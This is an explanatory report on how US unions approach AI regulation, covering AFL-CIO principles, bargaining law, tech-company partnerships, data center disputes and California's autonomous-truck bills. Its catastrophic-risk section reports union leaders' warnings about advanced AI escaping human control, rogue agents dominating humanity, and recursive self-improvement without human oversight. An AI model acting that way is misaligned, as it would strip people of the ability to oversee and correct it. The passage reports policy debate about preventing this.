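# US labor unions and AI law, from the AFL-CIO to the Teamsters

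## What do US unions want from AI law?

Labor unions in the United States want binding rules on how employers use artificial intelligence (AI). They pursue these rules through collective bargaining with employers and through legislation in Congress and the states. Their demands cover the monitoring of workers, automated hiring and firing decisions, the replacement of workers by machines, and who gets the money that automation saves.

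Most of these unions belong to the American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations (AFL-CIO). Brady (2026) reported in *Can unions power the AI economy?* that the federation had 65 affiliated unions with about 15 million workers when it held its four-yearly convention in June 2026. The affiliates, which range from teachers' unions to electricians' unions, elect their own leaders, negotiate their own contracts and decide whether to strike. The federation lobbies, runs political campaigns and trains union staff. It can suspend or expel an affiliate, but it cannot order one to accept or refuse a contract clause on AI. A set of AFL-CIO principles is therefore a common lobbying position, and each union decides how to use it in contract negotiations.

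The Teamsters, whose members include truck, delivery and warehouse workers, do not belong to the AFL-CIO. The federation expelled them in 1957 over corruption in their leadership and took them back in 1987. They left in 2005, along with other large unions that thought the federation spent too little on recruiting new members. The Teamsters run their own campaign on AI, mainly about driverless trucks.

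Union contracts alone would reach few people, since only about one US employee in ten belonged to a union in 2024. The share was far higher in government than in the private sector, where it was 6 percent according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protects the right to form a union in most of the private sector, is also weak in practice. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to labor, points out that employers who break it pay no fines. Steffens testified before the House Committee on Education and the Workforce that a company that spies on union organizers may have to do no more than post a notice admitting it. The Center for American Progress adds that the Trump administration has gone further than any other in ceasing to enforce the Act.

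US unions ask for both laws on AI and stronger bargaining power for workers in general. A statute on AI would bind employers whether or not their workers had a union, but rules for one kind of software become outdated quickly. The Roosevelt Institute's *Good Labor Policy Is Good Technology Policy* (2024) argues for putting the emphasis on general bargaining power instead, so that workers can deal with each technology as it comes.

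### What an employer must bargain over

Under the 1935 Act, a private employer whose workers have a union must bargain in good faith over wages, hours and other conditions of employment, which lawyers call mandatory subjects. The employer may not change these until the two sides reach a deal or a genuine deadlock, but it may act alone on other matters.

The Supreme Court has never settled whether employers must bargain over a decision to automate. In *Fibreboard* (1964), it held that a manufacturer had to bargain before it replaced its maintenance staff with a contractor's workers doing the same job in the same plant. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wrote that investment in labor-saving machinery was a matter for management. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the Court ruled that a company need not bargain over a decision to close part of its business for economic reasons.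 It wrote that employers must bargain over a management decision that costs jobs only if the benefit to labor relations outweighs the burden on the business, but that they must bargain over the effects of such a decision. The Court expressly left the question of automation undecided.

Suppose an insurer with 200 unionized claims handlers in one office buys an AI system that reads claims and drafts decisions, and plans to cut 60 jobs. Either side could win the resulting dispute. The insurer will argue that the purchase is an investment, like Stewart's machinery. The union will argue that the company is having the same work done by a cheaper substitute, as in *Fibreboard*, and that the staff could have offered savings of their own.

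The insurer must still bargain over the effects, including who leaves first, severance pay, transfers and retraining, while the talks can still affect the outcome. If it wants to use the system's logs to rate or discipline the 140 people who stay, it must normally bargain over that as well. But the union may already have signed a contract with a management-rights clause, which can leave such choices to the employer. The insurer can also bargain to deadlock and then go ahead without the union's agreement. If it skips the talks on effects, the usual remedy is a limited amount of back pay, sometimes two weeks' worth.

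If its workers had no union, the same insurer could install the system and cut the jobs without talking to anyone. It would probably not owe the 60 days' notice that federal law requires before a mass layoff. For cuts of fewer than 500 jobs, that rule generally applies only when at least a third of a site's workforce is laid off, and cutting 60 of 200 jobs is 30 percent.

Government workers fall outside the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, and their bargaining rights vary by state. In its convention resolution *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), AFSCME, the main union of state and local government employees, complained that public employers call AI a management right to limit bargaining. The union resolved to insist that AI is a mandatory subject of bargaining at every level of government.

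### The eight principles of October 2025

The AFL-CIO, which then had 63 affiliates, set out its position in *Artificial Intelligence* on October 15, 2025. The document contains eight principles addressed to employers, developers and public agencies. The federation seldom specified a legal instrument, so the table gives the one each demand would need.

| Principle | Who would have to do what | Instrument | How specific |
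|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Labor rights and bargaining | Employers negotiate the adoption of new technology, give notice of job cuts, and offer displaced workers income support and retraining. They may not use AI against union organizing. | Contract where a union exists; otherwise a change in labor law | Requires notice, but sets no number of days |
| 2. Guardrails at work | Employers disclose what data they collect and obtain opt-in consent. A person reviews automated decisions, and workers can appeal. Employers test systems before and during use. | Statute or contract | The most specific of the eight |
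| 3. Copyright | Developers obtain consent and pay before they train AI on creative works. | Copyright law; contracts in the creative industries | Specific on consent and payment |
| 4. Training | Employers and agencies use joint labor-management programs and registered apprenticeships. | Contract, or conditions on public funds | Names the programs, but no budget |
| 5. Worker voice in research | Agencies that fund AI research require the involvement of workers and unions. | Conditions on grants | Mostly an aim |
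| 6. Transparency and accountability | Employers explain automated decisions and let workers override them without retaliation. Companies pay for harm they cause. | Statute; a contract could cover overrides | Specific on overrides; no size for penalties |
| 7. Government purchasing | Agencies refuse to buy unsafe systems and negotiate with unions at an early stage of development. | Purchasing rule, plus public-sector contracts | Specific on when to negotiate |
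| 8. Civil rights and democracy | Employers stop using systems that exclude people by race, gender, age or disability. People who use AI to undermine elections face penalties. | Civil rights and election law | Mostly an aim |

Even the specific demands leave legislators much to decide. The federation was precise about appeals, saying that workers should be able to challenge AI-driven decisions about scheduling, discipline, pay, hiring and firing. It was less precise about human review, saying that a human must review automated decisions but not whether this should happen before a decision takes effect or only when someone objects. Reviewing a dismissal beforehand is a modest burden. If software adjusts thousands of shifts a week, reviewing each change beforehand could cost more than the software saves, and a hurried reviewer might approve everything. The word "meaningfully" in the sixth principle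 alludes to that danger but provides no test for it.

Consent poses a similar problem because an employee who fears for her job may not feel free to refuse monitoring. The principles include no specific protection for workers who decline to opt in.

None of the eight would forbid an employer to replace a worker with a machine. The AFL-CIO wrote that AI should not become a tool to "jettison millions of workers", but it proposed no rule to enforce this. It asked for negotiation beforehand and help afterwards. The Teamsters go further for one occupation. They want a human-operator requirement, which would make it mandatory to have a trained person aboard an autonomous vehicle while it drives.

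### What the 2026 convention added

Resolution 7 from the AFL-CIO's Minneapolis convention, *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow*, restated the eight principles and turned them into a campaign with three objectives. Delegates passed it easily, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*.

The AFL-CIO's first priority is guardrails on AI. It now wants worker-centered AI legislation in every state. It also wants governments to keep AI from making decisions that determine people's rights, and not to use AI as an excuse to eliminate jobs.

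The second objective, guarantees for people who lose work, goes beyond the 2025 text, in which the AFL-CIO asked for notice, income support and retraining "if" AI displaced workers. In 2026 it described a "massive economic transition" already under way. It called for a stronger safety net, with responsibility shared by government, employers and technology companies, and for bargaining, legislation and executive action to prevent job losses.

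The third demand is a share of the gains from AI. The AFL-CIO demanded economic policies that let workers benefit from what technology earns, and it repeated that employers, including public ones, must bargain over AI. But Resolution 7 contains no specific mechanism for sharing the gains, such as an AI tax, a public dividend or a shorter working week. Two months later, AFSCME called for taxes on the AI industry to pay for retraining and support, modeled on Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade.

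### Proposals for Congress

For bills and programs, the AFL-CIO relies partly on allied think tanks and on its Technology Institute, which its president, Liz Shuler, created in 2021. In spring 2026 the institute and three partner groups led a letter to Congress, published in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The signatories were responding to the Trump administration's push for federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. They asked instead for a federal baseline of protection that states could exceed.

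Two bills in Congress, both listed by the Center for American Progress, come close to the second principle. The Stop Spying Bosses Act would restrict workplace surveillance and make employers disclose it. The No Robot Bosses Act would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system for decisions such as hiring and firing.

The unions' older priority is the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act, which would introduce fines for employers who break labor law and make it easier for new unions to get a first contract. The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* puts the act at the top of its list, alongside a ban on the worst uses of AI. The think tank returned to the act on November 30, 2026, in *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a brief in a joint series with the AFL-CIO's institute. In the brief, Margaret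 Poydock and Samantha Sanders argue that workers are best placed to see how AI affects their jobs, and note that unions have already won contract limits on surveillance and protections against displacement. The PRO Act would help more workers bargain with their employers, but it would not by itself settle whether the insurer with 200 claims handlers must bargain over the purchase of its AI system.

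Another weakness of bargaining one company at a time is that a firm that accepts limits on AI may have to compete with firms that have none. In November 2026, the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* proposed remedying this with sectoral bargaining, which sets terms for a whole industry, and industry boards that set standards.

The first brief in the joint series, the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, is about people who have already lost their jobs. Mary Beech, who wrote it, wants unemployment insurance to pay more, last longer, and cover more workers on more uniform terms. She would also change the incentives that now give employers reasons to resist claims, and improve the delivery of benefits and the data behind them.

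Beech is wary of a separate program for victims of AI. Someone would have to decide who qualifies, and Congress would have to keep renewing it. If the insurer cuts 60 jobs in a year when it also loses customers, it is hard to tell which of the 60 workers AI displaced. Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance, the program AFSCME takes as its model, lapse in 2022, and by the AFL-CIO's count in Resolution 7, nearly 200,000 workers have gone without its help. General unemployment insurance looks like the safer option, though it does nothing to make AI companies pay.

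### Shuler's position, and the employers' objection

Shuler's core demand has changed little since 2023, but her language has hardened. On August 29, 2023, during the Hollywood writers' and actors' strikes, she called on unions to lead the effort to stop job losses to AI. She spoke mainly of fear, and of hope that technology could improve work. *Unions Must Be at Forefront of AI Battle, AFL-CIO President Says* (Kullgren, 2023) also reported an AFL-CIO poll in which 70 percent of workers worried about being replaced. That December, she entered a partnership with Microsoft.

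At Georgetown University on October 30, 2025, Shuler said the labor movement is not against technology: "What we are is anti-greed." She has used the phrase since. *AFL-CIO's Shuler*, published in the left-wing labor paper People's World, reports that she asked for guardrails as well as contracts. On April 16, 2026, standing beside Senator Bernie Sanders, she called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous", as quoted in Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026).

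Later statements put more blame on politicians. In a 2026 talk covered in the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*, Shuler called unregulated AI "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime" and complained that neither party had the will to legislate. She cited an AFL-CIO survey of more than 1,200 workers, 95 percent of whom opposed using AI to hire, fire or set pay. If she meant this as a call for a ban, it goes further than the principles, which would still let employers use AI for such decisions, subject to review and appeal. In October, before the midterm elections, the Swedish working-life magazine Arbetsvärlden reported in *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026) that she saw AI as the greatest threat to jobs in a very long time and that President Trump disagreed.

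Alongside her warnings, she tells employers that technology turns out better when workers help design it. In June 2026 she told Brady that companies should "get workers in the lab". Her 2023 speech gave an example of what can go wrong otherwise. Software at some unionized hotels scheduled expensive rooms first, which made shifts harder and less predictable. A housekeeper could have warned the designers. AFSCME also says that systems chosen without workers' input fail and waste money. The claim is plausible, but neither organization supports it by comparing projects that involved workers with projects that did not. It is also more likely to hold for tools that assist workers than for tools meant to replace them, because workers consulted about their own replacement have good reason to want the project to fail.

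Employers object that bargaining and review slow down useful technology. A company that must negotiate first may lose months to a rival that doesn't have to, and paying a person to check every automated decision reduces the savings that justified the system. The Supreme Court gave this argument weight in 1981, when it cited management's need for speed, flexibility and secrecy. In national politics, the same argument is framed as a race with China. There was also no clear evidence of harm to jobs when the principles came out. Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* cited Yale Budget Lab research that had found no clear disruption of the labor market, though the research extends only to autumn 2025.

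Shuler's answer, in the AFL-CIO press release that launched the principles, was to "reject the false choice" between competitiveness and workers' rights. At Georgetown she argued that AI that makes jobs easier also raises productivity, so companies benefit too. This is a fair reply to the charge that unions oppose technology, but some bargaining will still delay systems that work well. The better defense of that delay is that workers bear the harm from wrongful dismissals and unsafe work quotas if nobody checks for them.

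### Catastrophic risk

The principles barely address the dangers that most worry AI safety researchers, such as advanced models that escape human control or help someone build a weapon. The AFL-CIO asked for tests of AI systems and for liability when they harm workers or the public, but it proposed no special rules for the most powerful models and no limits on their development. Yet in the press release that launched the principles, Lorena Gonzalez described unregulated AI as "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". Gonzalez is president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, the AFL-CIO's state body, often called the California Labor Federation.

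Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), an AFL-CIO affiliate, has gone much further. On September 15, 2026, she spoke in Washington at the Pro-Human Assembly, organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The event aimed to get Congress to curb AI faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Shuler appeared there too, according to *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026), from the World Socialist Web Site, which is hostile to both leaders.

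Five days later, in her column *AI safety must be the priority* (American Federation of Teachers, 2026), Weingarten urged officials to make safety as important as innovation. She wrote that warnings about rogue AI agents that could dominate or even extinguish humanity "are no longer the stuff of science fiction" (quoted in VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*).

On December 1, Weingarten (2026) called in *We Must Keep Humans in Control* for an immediate pause on frontier systems, the most advanced ones, where they pose potentially catastrophic risks, until enforceable and independently verified safeguards exist. She also wants a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system modifies itself to become more capable without meaningful human oversight. Neither the eight principles nor Resolution 7 contains anything comparable. She wrote that the AFT would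 still work with technology companies that accept binding safeguards.

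## Do unions work with AI companies or against them?

Several of the largest unions do both. Weingarten's teachers' union uses AI companies' money to train its members while asking for a pause on those companies' most advanced systems. The AFL-CIO wants laws to limit AI at work and has partnered with Microsoft since December 2023. The construction unions cooperate most with the industry because it gives their members jobs.

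### The Microsoft partnership

On December 11, 2023, Microsoft and the AFL-CIO announced what they called the first agreement between a labor organization and a technology company to focus on AI (Microsoft, 2023). They set three goals: to teach workers and union leaders about AI, to bring workers' views into the development of the technology, and to jointly promote public policy on skills.

Microsoft promised teaching sessions with its own experts from early 2024, online material, and workshops for particular occupations through 2026. It would also host "labor summits", starting with a few industries, where workers and union leaders would give feedback to the people who design its AI products. The partners did not say what would happen if the developers refused a change that workers asked for.

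The joint policy work covered registered apprenticeships, funding for career and technical education, and economic support for workers. A software company and a union federation can easily agree on these subjects. The announcement did not commit Microsoft to supporting human review of dismissals, limits on workplace surveillance or a duty to bargain before adopting AI, all of which the AFL-CIO later included in its eight principles.

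The agreement also included a neutrality framework, under which Microsoft would respect its employees' right to join any AFL-CIO affiliate and would negotiate contracts with the unions they formed. The framework applies to Microsoft as an employer, so a company that buys its software, like the insurer with 200 claims handlers, takes on no duty to its own staff under it.

### What neutrality changed at Microsoft

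In an ordinary organizing drive, a union collects signatures and asks the employer for recognition. The employer can refuse and insist on a government-run election, then spend the weeks before the vote campaigning against the union. Under a neutrality agreement, the employer agrees not to campaign and may also agree to recognize the union once a majority of workers have signed up.

Microsoft made a neutrality agreement with the Communications Workers of America (CWA), an AFL-CIO affiliate, in June 2022, when it needed regulators' approval to buy the video game company Activision Blizzard. The CWA had raised doubts about the purchase but supported it after the agreement. Microsoft promised to stay neutral, to let workers choose a union through a quick and confidential process, and to take unresolved disputes to arbitration, which gave the union a way to enforce the other promises.

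In early 2022, before Microsoft took it over, Activision refused to recognize a union of testers at its Raven Software studio. The testers had to hold an election, which they won 19 to 3. Microsoft, by contrast, recognized a union at its game company ZeniMax in January 2023, after about 300 testers signed cards or used an online portal. In March 2024, after Microsoft had taken over Activision, a group of about 600 more testers voted 390 to 8 to unionize.

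By August 2025, the CWA counted about 3,500 union members at Microsoft, roughly 3 percent of the company's US workforce. Nearly all of them worked on video games, and the CWA had already won neutrality at the game studios, so their numbers are better evidence for the CWA's own agreement than for the AFL-CIO's wider framework.

Neutrality makes it easier to form a union, but the union must still win a contract. The ZeniMax testers did not get theirs until mid-2025, though they had settled its terms on AI in December 2023. Those terms require ZeniMax to notify the union when AI may affect members' work and to bargain over the effects if the union asks. This gives a few hundred testers an enforceable version of what the AFL-CIO wants for everyone. It does not guarantee their jobs, and Microsoft cut about 9,000 positions across the company in July 2025, some of them in games.

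### Has the partnership delivered?

A month after the 2023 announcement, Philip Freeman of the European Trade Union Institute pointed out in Social Europe's *AFL-CIO/Microsoft AI partnership* that little was known about the terms beyond the joint press release. The deal was not a collective agreement and did not appear to be any other kind of binding contract, so it would depend on Microsoft's goodwill. If the company changed its attitude to unions, the AFL-CIO might have no remedy. Freeman also doubted whether the partnership would reach ChatGPT's developers at OpenAI, which Microsoft backed but did not run. He still saw value in it, because unions that understand AI can negotiate better contracts.

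Ben Armstrong, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said the partnership between Microsoft and the AFL-CIO would succeed if workers' views and demands for transparency led to changes in the software's design. He expected some conflict, since a worker may suggest ways to do a task better while the developers are trying to automate it completely. His comments appeared in *Microsoft and AFL-CIO Partner on Developing AI*, published by SHRM, an association of human resources managers.

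Shuler defended the partnership in her June 2026 interview with Brady. She said it grew out of a meeting with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, where they found common ground on preparing workers for new technology. The two organizations now cooperate on training and policies for responsible AI, and she wished more executives would take the same "leap of faith". But she did not name a product that Microsoft had changed at workers' request, a law the partners had helped pass, or the number of people they had trained. Her account supports the claim that the partnership is active, but it does not meet Armstrong's test.

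Training is the easiest part to verify. In April 2026, Microsoft and North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), an alliance of 14 construction unions, began offering free AI courses and credentials to millions of construction workers, according to Axios' *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom* (2026). They had already trained 1,500 instructors in a pilot, according to BriefGlance's *Building a Smarter Future* (2026). This was a separate agreement, though, and a course on using AI doesn't give workers a say in whether their employer adopts it.

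### The teachers' academy

Weingarten's union, the AFT, made the best-known training deal in July 2025, when it founded the National Academy for AI Instruction with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies pledged about $23 million over five years, more than half of it from Microsoft. Anthropic contributed $500,000 for the first year. The academy was meant to train 400,000 teachers, around one in ten in the country, at a center in Manhattan and online.

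The union gets training that many school districts could not afford, and a say in what teachers learn about AI. The companies get access to a large group of potential users. OpenAI provided part of its share as computing access and technical help, so some teachers will probably learn on its products and then want them at school. Taking the money might also make a union reluctant to criticize the donors. Weingarten's call for a pause suggests that the AFT is still free to criticize them, though it is little evidence of how the academy teaches.

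### What the construction unions get

In their March 2026 agreement with OpenAI, the building trades unions offer labor and political support in exchange for jobs. OpenAI plans to run 10 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030 and estimates that this will take about 20 percent more skilled tradespeople than the country has, according to the contractors' association GBCA. The company put $1.5 million into training and recruitment, but the unions care more about who gets hired. They and their contractors spend $2.5 billion on training every year, according to NABTU (2026).

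In return, OpenAI gets help with construction and an agreement to cooperate on policy and on "project entitlement", the zoning and other approvals a developer needs before building. NABTU's president, Sean McGarvey, told Axios that communities are more comfortable with a data center when respected local people speak up for it.

The first project under the agreement was the Stargate campus that OpenAI and Oracle are building in Saline Township, Michigan. It should employ more than 2,500 tradespeople and apprentices, according to NABTU's *North America's Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement* (2026). All 14 unions will work there under a national labor agreement for the trades. Such a contract binds the contractors who sign it, so the electricians in Michigan have firmer rights than the AFL-CIO appears to have against Microsoft. But those rights concern the construction of the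 campus, and OpenAI announced no promise about how its models would affect other people's jobs.

More deals followed in August 2026, with Meta and with the investment firm BlackRock (2026). By October, the electricians' and plumbers' unions had joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in a campaign against bans on data center construction (Bomey, 2026, *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*).

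### The dispute over data centers

Data centers account for only 2.3 percent of US construction spending, based on figures in Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). They matter to the unions because other work has become scarce. Without data centers, private nonresidential construction spending would have fallen by nearly 8 percent in the year to June 2026, according to *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). In July, data center spending reached a record $6.5 billion and accounted for all the growth in nonresidential construction.

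The work is also concentrated in a few places. Mills Rodrigo reported that data centers in Northern Virginia have greatly increased working hours for members of Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), which covers the Washington, D.C. area. Data centers make up 60 percent of the work at an IBEW local in Columbus, Ohio, according to an apprentice quoted in Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026). Union members do most of the construction work at Google's data centers, according to the company in Fortune (2026).

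The IBEW asked its roughly 900,000 members in May 2026 to lobby Congress against any ban on data center construction and for strong labor standards on the projects. Its suggested message, quoted in E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*, was that bans destroy well-paid union jobs and deprive communities of tax revenue. Don Slaiman, the political coordinator of Local 26, made the fullest public case for building them in the *New York Times* in August. He called data centers "the best opportunity in generations for blue-collar workers". The boom had let his local take on hundreds of new apprentices. He argued that people who want to keep streaming films, banking online and using chatbots should accept the buildings that make this possible, and that if unions refuse the work, it will go to states where unions are weaker.

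That last argument is sound against a ban in one state, but not against a national moratorium, which would leave no other state to move to. It is also getting weaker as local restrictions spread. By December 2026, five states had suspended approvals of new data centers and about 700 cities and counties had passed bans or pauses, according to Labor Notes. The IBEW's better argument is the loss of wages and apprenticeships, which a national ban would also cause.

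Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied to Slaiman in the *Guardian* in September. He argued that labor should unite against data center construction because of the technology it makes possible. His union has called for limits on data centers, as have the flight attendants' union and National Nurses United. Labor Notes reported that their main concerns are surveillance, automation and the use of AI to defeat unions. Clerks get no work from building data centers, and the software that runs there may later do their jobs.

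A moratorium on data center construction would address this only indirectly. The country's more than 4,000 existing data centers would keep running, and employers could still use AI to monitor or replace staff. It would help office workers mainly by giving the AI industry a reason to want federal safeguards passed, because the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026 would stop construction only until those safeguards exist.

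Some construction workers do not share their leaders' enthusiasm. Members of nine union locals complained to Labor Notes about working conditions and a loss of power on the job. A union steward at an Amazon site in California described 58-hour weeks in crowded conditions, and the apprentice in Columbus said there were almost no experienced electricians to teach her. Both used pseudonyms because union officers did not want public criticism of the projects. Labor Notes is sympathetic to dissenting members, and nine locals are a small sample, but the complaints are relevant to Slaiman's claim about apprenticeships. An apprentice who spends a boom doing repetitive work without good teachers may be poorly prepared when it ends.

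In *Construction's Data Center Gamble* (2026), Mark Erlich, a former carpenters' union leader, doubted that the boom could solve the building trades' problems and urged them to keep organizing. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argued that AI companies need the construction unions' support because the public has turned against data centers. It suggested that these unions could bring labor's two sides together by asking in return for job protection and a share of profits for other workers. The announced agreements with OpenAI contain no such terms.

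### Why the AFL-CIO does not back a moratorium

The federation's own members are split. NABTU is one of its most powerful groups, and NABTU's affiliates would lose work under a moratorium. The nurses have endorsed the Sanders bill. The Real News also counted the flight attendants among the bill's supporters, but Bloomberg Law reported in June 2026 that they had not formally endorsed it, although their president, Sara Nelson, wanted a slowdown. Affiliates can leave the federation, as the Teamsters did in 2005, so Shuler has good reason to avoid siding with either group.

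Delegates at the AFL-CIO's June 2026 convention chose instead to set conditions on data center construction. They demanded union labor and asked technology companies to pay their share of energy and water costs. They also called for rules on AI at work. Shuler had already called the choice between jobs and communities false. Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, told Axios that the country could build data centers responsibly and that hospitals and universities need them.

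This compromise gives the construction unions what they want now, since they can negotiate for union labor project by project, while the other affiliates must wait for legislators to pass rules on AI. Nelson said the resolution fell short and wanted all the unions to work out together how AI affects their industries. The federation's position also restrains affiliates without construction members. Weingarten appeared with Sanders in April when he called for a moratorium, but said in May that the AFT did not support one and was "deferring to the AFL-CIO". The American Association of University Professors, an AFT affiliate, had endorsed the moratorium.

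### Unions on both sides of the permitting law

The same division appeared in the fight over the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects. The Senate passed it in November 2026, and President Trump signed it on December 3. The law applies to far more than data centers. CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* called it the biggest overhaul of the permitting process in decades.

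The building trades strongly supported the permitting bill. The Laborers' union, with about 540,000 members, urged the House to pass it, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Laborers' union urges House to pass Senate-approved permitting bill* (2026). The Boilermakers Union (2026) said that unpredictable permitting had kept skilled workers waiting for jobs, and that the bill preserved environmental reviews and public input.

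The West Coast dockworkers' union disagreed on that last point. In its letter to House members, the ILWU (2026) objected that the bill would shorten environmental reviews, limit court challenges and let developers build data centers on public land. It regretted that the bill lacked three Democratic senators' amendment to keep data centers off national forests and Interior Department land. The flight attendants, whose letter appears in Johnson (2026), *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA*, asked Congress to start again in 2027 with federal minimum standards for jobs and the environment, and local negotiation over each project. Johnson also listed National Nurses United, the National Education Association and several public-employee unions as opponents.

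## Why have the Teamsters not won a human-operator law for autonomous trucks in California?

The California Legislature has twice passed a Teamsters bill requiring a trained person aboard every heavy autonomous vehicle, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2023 and again in 2024. The Teamsters are outside the AFL-CIO, but the California Labor Federation helped them with the 2023 bill. State law had already let the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), whose director the governor appoints, decide whether to allow driverless trucks, and the DMV allowed them in April 2026. The Teamsters are now challenging the DMV in court and hope the next governor will reverse its decision.

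### What the 2023 bill would have changed

In 2023, California's rules were stricter than anything the Teamsters proposed. The state had banned autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more about a decade earlier, so companies could not test a self-driving truck on public roads even with a driver at the wheel. DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* that no other state had such a ban. But the ban was a DMV regulation, so the DMV could lift it without the Legislature's approval. The department was already considering doing so when the Assembly voted on the Teamsters' bill, according to CCJ's *California driverless truck ban heads to state Senate*.

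Assembly Bill (AB) 316 would have taken that decision away from the DMV. Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry introduced it in January 2023. The Teamsters were its sponsor, meaning the outside group that proposed the bill and campaigned for it.

The bill's final text appears in CalMatters' *AB 316* (2023). Its main clause would have barred autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more from public roads "without a human safety operator physically present". That threshold covers buses and large delivery trucks as well as semi-trucks, which can weigh 80,000 pounds. The operator would have had to know how to drive the vehicle and shut it off, and meet the state and federal qualifications for that type of vehicle. For a semi-truck, this means a commercial driver's license.

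The bill would also have produced evidence about the technology. Manufacturers testing heavy vehicles would have had 10 days to report any collision that caused damage, injury or death. Once a year, they would also have had to report every "disengagement", when the autonomous mode shuts off because it has failed or because safety requires it. The annual report would have had to describe, in language a nontechnical person could understand, the type of road, the weather, the traffic and who or what switched the system off.

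The DMV would then have evaluated the effects on safety and transportation jobs and recommended, in a report, whether to keep the human-operator requirement. The report would have been due by January 1, 2029, or five years after testing began, whichever came later. The DMV would have had to wait another year after a legislative hearing on the report, and get express authorization from both the Legislature and the governor, before it could permit driverless heavy vehicles.

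The industry called this a ban, which Aguiar-Curry rejected as a "disheartening mischaracterization". Smart Cities Dive quoted her as arguing that companies could still test and deploy autonomous trucks anywhere in California with an operator aboard. That was true of her bill, which was more permissive than the DMV's ban. But the industry was partly right, because the bill could have kept driverless trucks off the road for years. Testing began in August 2026. If it had begun then under AB 316 and the DMV had taken all the time allowed, the report would have come out in August 2031 and no driverless truck could have operated before August 2032. The DMV also had to produce the report only if the Legislature funded it, so legislators could have prolonged the operator requirement by withholding the money.

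Such a delay matters to these companies because their main product is a truck that needs no driver. Drivers' pay and benefits are roughly 40 percent of the cost of running a truck in the United States, and federal rules limit a driver to 11 hours at the wheel before a long rest. If each truck has to carry a qualified operator, the company running it loses much of the saving on pay and perhaps the ability to run it through the night.

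### The veto, and why legislators let it stand

The Assembly passed AB 316 by 69 to 4 in May 2023 and the Senate passed it by 36 to 2 in September, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2023). Highway safety groups supported it. Driverless technology companies, Silicon Valley lobbyists and chambers of commerce opposed it, as did the governor's business development office, which warned that the bill would push self-driving technology companies out of the state.

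Newsom vetoed the bill on September 22. He wrote that existing rules were sufficient and that "this bill is not needed at this time", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV*. He noted that the DMV could suspend or revoke a company's permit, and he told the state's labor agency to work with interested groups on how to limit job losses.

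Governor Newsom had said in May that he had "great confidence" in the DMV's director, Steve Gordon, a Silicon Valley businessman he had appointed. Many legislators did not share his trust in the agency. Laura Friedman, who chaired the Assembly Transportation Committee, said at a hearing that the DMV had "not done a great job of regulating this space". San Francisco's fire chief had complained that robotaxis obstructed emergency crews and that their operators were slow to move them.

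On October 2, 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had hit her. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles. Newsom could point out that the DMV had used the powers he described, but the Teamsters could reply that it acted only after someone was badly hurt, and that an 80,000-pound truck on a highway might have killed her.

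AB 316 had passed with more votes than an override of the veto required. An override takes two-thirds of each house, which is 54 of 80 votes in the Assembly and 27 of 40 in the Senate, and the bill had exceeded those thresholds by 15 and 9 votes. Legislators returned in January 2024 and had until March 3 to act, but LegiScan lists no override vote.

California legislators almost never override a governor, and last did so in 1979. To override Newsom's 2023 veto of AB 316, the Democrats who controlled both houses would have had to publicly defeat the leader of their own party and then ask him to sign their other bills. Unions needed his signature too. Six days after the veto, he signed a higher minimum wage for fast-food workers, one of labor's main goals that year. The need to stay on good terms with Newsom probably explains the lack of an override better than any change of mind about trucks,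 because the Legislature soon passed almost the same bill again.

That second bill, AB 2286, also by Aguiar-Curry, had the same weight threshold and human-operator requirement, and moved the earliest deadline for the DMV's report to January 1, 2030, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)* (2024). Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In 2025, Aguiar-Curry tried a narrower approach with AB 33, which would have required an operator on autonomous vehicles that deliver goods to homes and businesses. AB 33 had not become law when the DMV finished its own rules.

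### What the DMV allowed in 2026

The DMV proposed to end the ban in April 2025, revised its proposal that December and adopted the final rules on April 28, 2026. Companies must test with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply for a permit to carry freight commercially. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) set the minimum for heavy vehicles at 500,000 miles of testing in each phase.

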